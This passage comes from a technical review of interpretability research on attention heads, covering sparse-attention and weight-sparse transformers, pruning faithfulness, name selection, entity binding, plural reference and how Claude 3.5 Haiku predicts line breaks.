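Draye and colleagues tested whether fewer connections make a model easier to explain. They ranked heads by their effect on a task and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a copying task, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across the other tasks and both models, the originals needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse versions and 5.4 to 97 times as many individual connections. The test switches off everything outside the circuit at once, so the circuits could leave out parts that cancel each other, as Bushnaq and colleagues' pruned graphs did.

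For the attribution graphs, the team trained one cross-layer transcoder on the original GPT-2 and another on the sparse version. They built ten graphs and counted how many heads and query-key pairs (one head's connection between two positions) carried 90% of an edge between two features. On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads, so most of the reduction comes from each head using fewer connections. Closed connections contribute exactly zero, so the team didn't need to test them, which cut the time per graph from hours to minutes.

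These comparisons are with the original GPT-2. A dense copy given the same additional training would be a better control, since further training can change a model's circuits even without gates.

### "Large" and "small"

The prompt *The opposite of "large" is "* shows the difference most clearly. In both models, features for "large" connect directly to the output "small". Five heads account for 80% of that connection in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the other. All five are in late layers and attend from the last token, the opening quotation mark, to "large". They work in parallel, so there are no chains of heads to trace.

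To find out why these heads attend to "large", Draye and colleagues calculated how strongly every other feature in the graph influenced the query vector at the last token and the key vector at "large". For one head in layer 8, the strongest influences were:

| Side | Position of the features | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The last token | Text inside quotation marks |
| Key | "large" | Size and quantity (three features) |
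| Key | "opposite" | Opposition and comparison (two features) |

The paper's diagrams swap the labels of the two sides, but its text and the token positions support this reading. The "opposite" features are on an earlier token, so they can affect the key at "large" only through K-composition.

Draye and colleagues say that this agrees with the antonym case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The agreement is only partial, because the "opposite" features in Haiku acted through the query. In the sparse GPT-2, the query seems to encode little more than "inside quotation marks", and the information that an opposite is expected comes from the key. The method also lists the features on each side separately, so it doesn't show which query feature matches which key feature. These results are attributions, so the next step would be to suppress the "opposite" features in the key and check whether the five heads stop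 attending to "large".

### Setting most weights to zero

Sparse attention reduces the number of connections between tokens, but each remaining connection still compares dense query and key vectors. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues make the weights themselves sparse. They train models from scratch on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number they keep over the first half of training, and in one of the models about 99% of the weights are zero. They also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network, including the queries, keys and values.

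Each number in a query or key, called a channel, then has few connections to the rest of the model, and many can be interpreted without an SAE. Most of the models have heads with only 16 dimensions, so an attention score is a sum of at most 16 products, each between a query channel and a key channel, instead of a sum over thousands of feature pairs.

Gao and colleagues found the circuit for a task by learning which channels and neurons they could replace with their average values while keeping the task loss below a target. When sparse and dense models had a similar overall loss, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

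### Attention in the circuits

In one task, a single head closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The head's key detects quotation marks, its value carries which kind they are, and its query is nearly constant. The head therefore favors quotation marks almost regardless of the current token, as it would with a query bias. To test this, Gao and colleagues fixed the query channel at a constant value on all their training text. This raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as setting the channel to zero did.

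A second circuit tracks whether the variable `current` is a set or a string, and it works much like induction. After `current = set()`, a head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the `set()` token. When the variable appears again, a head in layer 6 matches the name in its query with the copied name in the key, and moves the type to the final token. The attention in this circuit uses four query and key channels and three value channels, though these have 100 connections to the rest of the network.

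The third circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, and the model uses the average as a measure of nesting depth. The same nesting should therefore seem shallower in a longer text. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them in a text of 100 tokens average 0.02, while one in a text of 10 tokens averages 0.1. As predicted, the unpruned model closed long nested lists with too few brackets. When extra open brackets were put in a comment before a flat list, it closed the list with too many. These are good tests of this account of the circuit because they check its predictions about mistakes the unpruned model will make on new inputs.

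Some parts of these models are harder to understand. The simple description of the bracket circuit covers 6 channels with 283 connections, but leaves out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 connections. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe when each weight matters, then tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions held up for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. The study sampled only MLP weights, so we don't know the figures for attention weights.

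### When pruning loses the attention pattern

A sparse model still needs pruning before its circuits are small enough to read, and pruning can change what the model does. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained weight-sparse models on children's stories and largely confirmed that they have smaller circuits, then compared the circuits with the full models they came from.

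One circuit predicts "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. In the full model, the circuit's attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key channels left, so all its attention scores are equal and it attends evenly to every token. It still gets the right answer because its value channels are active almost only on names. Someone who looked only at the pruned circuit would conclude that the head doesn't select the name.

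If a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, it moves a tenth as much information from the name as it would by attending only to the name. The final normalization can compensate for this weaker signal, as it does in self-repair. When Drori froze the normalization factors at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

He also pruned a model on an invented task in which a male name must lead to "is" and a female name to "when". About 30 channels and neurons were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for the real pronoun task at a similar loss. So a small circuit that solves a task is weak evidence that the model solves it that way.

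Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. He replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but he suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones.

### Do the circuits carry over to dense models?

A faithful explanation of a sparse model may still be wrong for a dense one. This matters less if a developer deploys the sparse model, because the explanation then applies to the system people use. But to explain the original GPT-2, we need evidence that the sparse and dense models work alike.

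Draye and colleagues want sparse training to reorganize the model's computation, and their comparison with the original GPT-2 shows that it does. On two tasks, the most important heads in the two models overlapped by 40% to 50%. That figure depends on how many heads are listed, since two random lists of 20 heads out of 144 would share about 14%, and two random lists of 60 would share about 42%. The individual connections overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The five heads in the antonym example are therefore good candidates to test in the original model, but they don't explain how the original model finds "small".

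In support of their method, Gao and colleagues found that the long-list weakness also appeared in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models average over the text too. This finding doesn't show which heads do the averaging, or that they use the same signals as the sparse model.

The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two residual streams at each layer. Training rewarded both models for making the right predictions from translated activations. The researchers then changed a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model, it became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that helps predict a colon at the end of a line of code had a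 weaker effect. These results suggest that bridges can help researchers find some meaningful directions in a dense model. But the experiments edited the contents of the residual stream, not where heads attended, so they don't show that the dense model's query-key matches are the same as the sparse model's.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a model to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then directly compared the ten heads most involved in each version's circuit. The share of all listed heads that appeared on both lists was 0.67 when a fixed rule broke ties between equally ranked heads, but 0.03 when ties were broken at random. The higher figure came mostly from the fixed rule putting many tied heads in the same order on both lists. A separate analysis without ties gave an overlap of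 0.006, about what chance would produce.

This doesn't rule out a shared algorithm, because nothing makes separately trained models put the same job in the same numbered head. Sheng and Fu saw a common route in the examples they drew. A query-key match selects a position, a few value channels carry information from it, and later MLPs raise the score of the answer. But that description would fit most tasks that use attention, so it is weak evidence that the two models solve the proofs the same way.

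### Model sizes and costs

| Model | Size | What is sparse | What researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million parameters | Attention | Attribution graphs and task circuits |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Attention | Loss and retrieval from long texts |
| OLMo | 7 billion | Attention | Task circuits and benchmarks |
| Gao and colleagues' models | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Weights and activations | Circuits for short coding tasks |
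| Sheng and Fu's models | 416 million parameters, with up to 90% of weights at zero | Weights | Circuits for short proofs |

The reductions of 16.1 and 3.4 times apply only to GPT-2, because training a cross-layer transcoder on OLMo required too much compute. Adding sparse attention takes fairly little compute. Draye and colleagues trained each of their two main models on a single GPU, which took one week for GPT-2 and two for OLMo.

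Weight sparsity takes far more compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Making the weights sparser also makes a model of a given size less capable. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves the balance between capability and interpretability. However, the 2026 conference version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. Much of the extra compute is needed because GPUs multiply full blocks of numbers quickly but gain little speed from zeros scattered through them.

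Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They suggest using bridges to study one narrow but important kind of behavior in a dense model, such as deception or refusal. This would need a much smaller sparse model than explaining everything the dense model does.

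## What the limits change in accounts of how information moves

Researchers have repeatedly studied a few tasks in ordinary dense models, using newer methods each time. This lets us compare early and current explanations of how a model chooses between two names, looks up which item belongs to whom, and decides where to break a line of text. In the first two tasks, early accounts of what attention heads copy have held up better than early accounts of how the heads select it.

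### Choosing between two names

The formal name of the "Mary" task is indirect-object identification. For sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in seven groups that do most of the work in GPT-2 Small. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. At the last token, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and write a signal that steers later heads away from the earlier one.
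3. Three name-mover heads use this signal in their queries, attend to "Mary" and copy it.

The evidence for copying was strong. If a name mover attends entirely to a name, that name is among the head's five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Selection was less clear. The S-inhibition heads send information about which name to avoid and where it first occurred, and the position matters more. Wang and colleagues traced the position signal to the heads that detect the repetition, but they didn't determine whether it encoded the token's place in the text, the distance between the two mentions of "John", or something else.

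"Interpretability in the Wild" also reported that its circuit was incomplete. By itself, the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a logit difference that is normally 3.56. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

### Before or after "and"

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues used their attention-output SAEs to identify the position signal. They removed features one at a time and found three in layer 5 that mattered most. These features activate on a repeated name, and which ones activate depends on whether the name first appeared before or after "and". The three features come mainly from one induction head, whose attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both cases.

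The team then tested this without the SAE. They changed all the names and added filler both before the sentence and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". They then inserted the two induction layers' outputs from the altered text into the original run. The model kept about 93% of its preference for the correct name, on a scale where deleting these outputs gives 0%. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%. The signal therefore depends much more on "and" than on any count of tokens.

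Their analysis also changed the account of how the model selects a name. When the sentence begins "John and Mary", a query feature for a repeated name that came before "and" matches a key feature for names after "and". This match raises the attention score of "Mary", so an S-inhibition head partly directs attention to the right name rather than only away from the wrong one. With "Mary and John", the corresponding match lowers the score of "John". Eight feature pairs accounted for 62% of the variance in the terms the team examined, but those terms covered only one S-inhibition head's effect on one name mover.

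### Whether all prompts share a circuit

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace a separate circuit for each prompt, using 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits form two clean clusters, one for each name order, and the wording makes little difference. In Pythia-160M, they form many smaller clusters based on the wording. So neither model has one fixed circuit for the task.

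The two clusters in GPT-2 share many signals, but one of the main name movers receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labeled "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes the same signal at "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the correct name comes first, it can't be the second item, and the signals have vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

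The label for the second item is close to Kissane and colleagues' feature for a name after "and", although ACC++ doesn't use an SAE. Both analyses also involve the same S-inhibition head and the same name mover. This agreement is better evidence than an automatic label alone. The account of the other order is weaker, because "structural" could describe many tokens in the sentence.

Franco and colleagues also translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The heads were often the same across languages, but some of the signals they used were specific to one language.

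### The errors the circuit leaves out

GPT-2 Small sometimes outputs the repeated name, and an explanation of how it selects a name should also account for those mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the original 26-head circuit with the full model under mean ablation. The two agreed on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong, where the circuit usually gave the correct name instead.

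The team then searched for missing heads and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the circuit. On new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The extended circuit also did better than a control that only added a bias toward the repeated name, which could reproduce errors by itself because there were only two possible answers.

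For some errors, the researchers could trace what the added heads do. In one prompt, the added heads change the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, which changes the circuit's answer from "Sara" to the model's actual answer, "Courtney". In another, they change the keys at a name, so that one name mover copies "Katie" less and a head that suppresses names suppresses it more. In both cases, the original circuit copied names correctly but lacked some of the computation that affects where its heads attend, and therefore which name it copies.

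### Which item belongs to whom

To answer "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to retrieve the name paired with "pie". Researchers call this entity binding. Studies of lists with two or three pairs supported a positional account, in which the model identifies "pie" as being in the second pair and then retrieves the name in that pair.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this account on longer lists and compared it with two alternatives. In the lexical account, the model uses the word in the question to find its partner. In the direct-pointer account, which the paper calls reflexive, an earlier step has already located the answer, and the last token holds a pointer to that word.

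To separate the accounts, they used pairs of prompts like these:

- **Original:** "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- **Altered:** "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They copied the residual stream at the last token from the altered prompt into the original, just before the model retrieves the answer. Each account predicts a different result:

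| What the last token holds | Value from the altered prompt | Answer in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the pair | Second | "jam" |
| Word in the question | "Ann" | "ale" |
| Pointer to the answer | "pie" | "pie" |

With 20 groups of items, position decided the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from groups near the indicated position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore modeled the logit of the answer in group $i$ as

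$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve around the position $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on where in the list $i_P$ is. The other two terms each add a weight, $w_{\text{lex}}$ or $w_{\text{ref}}$, to exactly one group, and that weight also depends on the group's place in the list. In Gemma-2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 is a perfect match. Exact position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely.

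The model needs the direct pointer because heads only attend backward, so nothing at "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" can depend on "tea". If the question is "Who loves tea?", a head can't find "Tim" by looking for a name already marked with "tea". An earlier step has to attend to "tea" and copy a pointer to "Tim" from there.

The patching result for "pie" doesn't prove that such a pointer exists, because the patch might have carried the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the altered prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. The model didn't output "cod" when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched the next one. So at the earlier layer the last token holds a pointer, which doesn't work if its target is missing from the prompt, and by the next layer it holds the answer.

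### Finding position and identity in the keys

These patches replaced the whole stream at one token, so they don't show which directions the heads compare. Lee and colleagues used contrastive covariances to look for those directions in prompts with nine items in nine boxes. They studied nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. Swapping either the order directions or the item-identity directions in these heads' keys shifted some attention to another box. Swapping both shifted most of it, and swapping random directions had a negligible effect.

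This supports the positional and lexical accounts at the level of individual heads. The low rank of the order subspace might help explain why the positional signal confuses neighboring groups, although nobody has tested that link. Lee and colleagues didn't look for the direct pointer. In their example of a divided attention score, the two subspaces left part of the score unexplained. The order directions also raised the score of one wrong box, and the identity directions raised the score of another. Someone looking only at the attention weights could easily have missed both increases.

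### Singular or plural

A pronoun can refer to more than one entity, so the model also has to identify which ones belong together. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) used prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a likely continuation. If "bike" replaces "sister", "her" becomes more likely. Replacing "and" with "with" also makes a plural pronoun less likely, an effect psychologists have also found in people.

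The study describes three groups of attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B. Pronoun interpretation heads link a pronoun to its earlier mention, such as "he" to "John". Plurality formation heads attend to the phrase that forms a group. Pronoun selection heads, in layer 23, attend from the last token to mentions of the people that the next pronoun will refer to.

Dang and colleagues tested what guides the selection heads by patching their queries, keys and values separately with vectors from a prompt that favors a singular pronoun. Patching the queries made no difference, but patching the keys or values at "sister" greatly lowered the probability of "them". In this comparison, the result therefore depends on information already present at "sister" rather than on a difference in the last token's query. In the binding experiments, by contrast, changing the last token was enough to redirect retrieval.

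It is less clear what that information is. "Sister" and "bike" differ both in whether they name a person and in whether they form a natural group with "Mary", so the patch may have moved either property. Comparing "and" to "with" helps because both people can stay the same. When the sentence uses "with", the main plurality formation head almost stops attending from the last token to the second person.

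The route between the groups of heads is also uncertain. A head writes at the position it attends from, so whatever the plurality formation head collects at the last token should reach the selection heads mainly through their queries. But patching the queries had no effect. The same head could also write something useful at "sister", but the published attention patterns don't show whether it does. A late MLP also strongly affects the pronoun, but its role is unknown.

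### Where to break a line

Texts such as source code and old emails often have a maximum line width. A model that continues such a text has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. It receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to estimate how many characters are in the current line, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

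Researchers studying how a model predicts line breaks first tried probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they hadn't separated the current character count from the line width. An attribution graph gave them a better account. In the graph, features for the current count and the previous line's width lead to features for being near the limit, which combine with features for the next word to predict a line break. In the attention score behind this prediction, a query feature for a current count of 35 to 50 characters matched a key feature at the last line break for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

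An attention map would show only that the head attends to a line break. It would not show the line width stored there, which matters just as it matters in the name task that "Mary" comes after "and". The feature pair identifies the width, but its ranges are too broad to explain why the model breaks a line at one word and not the next. Ten features cover counts from 1 to 150, and two or three are active at once with different strengths.

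Gurnee and colleagues suspected that these features were pieces of one continuous representation. They averaged the residual stream for each count and found that the 150 averages form a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among the averages. The line widths form a similar curve.

### How a head compares two curves

A simplified version shows why a curve is useful. If the model stored the count $c$ and the width $w$ along single directions, the attention score could depend only on their product, which grows with either number, so the score couldn't peak where $c$ is slightly below $w$.

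Suppose instead that each number is an angle on a circle, with 2° per character. A head can rotate one circle by the equivalent of five characters before comparing it with the other. The score is then $\cos(2°\,d)$, where $d = w - c - 5$, and it peaks when five characters are left, whatever the line width. The peak is very broad, but adding a second circle with 10° per character makes it sharper:

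| Characters left | First circle alone | Both circles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| 23 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| 41 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

The score rises again at 41 characters because the second circle has completed a full turn. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in Haiku. The softmax keeps these ripples from doing much harm. If we multiply the scores above by 10, the softmax gives a line break that leaves 5 characters about a thousand times the weight of one that leaves 41.

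In Haiku, the QK circuit of a "boundary head" rotates the curves in this way, so the head attends to the last line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head can't determine exactly how much space is left, because its output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the heads' combined output is a curve that distinguishes all the values in this range.

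The team also tested whether the curves affect where the model breaks lines. They edited the stream within the six dimensions for the current count, replacing the average for the real count with the average for a different count, and the model broke the line in a different place. Changing the two main dimensions for the number of characters left had a similar effect.

The feature account was therefore correct but unnecessarily complicated, because it described one rotation as many separate matches between ranges of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". However, they needed the features to find the curves, and they don't have a general method for finding such curves.

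### Counting with attention, and miscounting

Several heads also work together to produce the count. In the first layer, each of five heads attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This change indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The heads multiply this number by an average length of about four characters and adjust for longer or shorter tokens. Their combined estimate accounts for 93% of the variance in the true count, and adding heads from the next layer raises this to 97%. The line break acts as an attention sink here, but attention to it carries information.

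The researchers used this account to find a way to make the model miscount. In other texts, they noticed that heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into an ordinary passage, these heads attended to it, which disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones tended to be code or delimiters.

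The study doesn't explain how the model combines several previous lines into one estimate of the width, or how it adapts when the width changes. It also doesn't explain how the model handles uncertainty in its count, or a next word that spans several tokens.

Later work suggests that the curve has a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealized helix to the character counts of another model. The helix explained 69% of the variation between 20 and 150 characters but only 18% between 20 and 300. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found features with similar peaks in open models, but the automatic labels often left out their role in counting, so a researcher who searched by label could overlook them.

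### Circuits that hold for one template

The name circuits in GPT-2 depend on word order, and other circuits can be just as specific. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four tasks and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then tested whether each circuit did about as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit:

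| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In one binding example, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for questions about the first item in a list. It scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. This fits the finding that models rely on position to different degrees in different parts of a list.

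Mixing all the variants when searching for a circuit doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues combined addition and entity binding in one search, although the separate circuit for each task fails on the other's prompts. The search returned a single circuit that worked well on both tasks. Almost all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so a circuit that scores well can still contain two mechanisms.

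Subject-verb agreement is harder to judge. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found two groups of sentence templates in GPT-2 Small whose circuits had almost no overlap. But *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found an agreement circuit that controlled the verb across templates and with new subjects and verbs, although it failed when an adverb came before the verb. The first paper compared which connections a search selected, while the second moved activations between templates to see whether they still worked. The second test is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism, because two searches can select different parts of the same mechanism.

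### Long texts and large models

The best evidence on long texts comes from work on entity binding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested Gemma-2 2B with filler sentences between the groups, for a total length of up to about 10,000 tokens. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became less precise. At the maximum length, position carried almost no information for groups in the first half of the list, except the first one. This may help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of a long text. But the filler contained no other people or objects to track, so a real document would create more competition.

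The other studies used much shorter texts. The name and pronoun tasks fit into a sentence or two, Lee and colleagues' lists had nine pairs, and the line-breaking study used lines of up to 150 characters.

Evidence from larger models is also less detailed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but they patched the whole residual stream and didn't identify the query-key matches. Most of the detailed work on names is still on GPT-2 Small. Even in GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly affected the answer attended to neither name.

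Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, is the most capable model in which researchers have traced one of these three tasks through individual heads. None of the head-level studies covers a model released in 2026, or a text close to the hundreds of thousands of tokens that current models accept.
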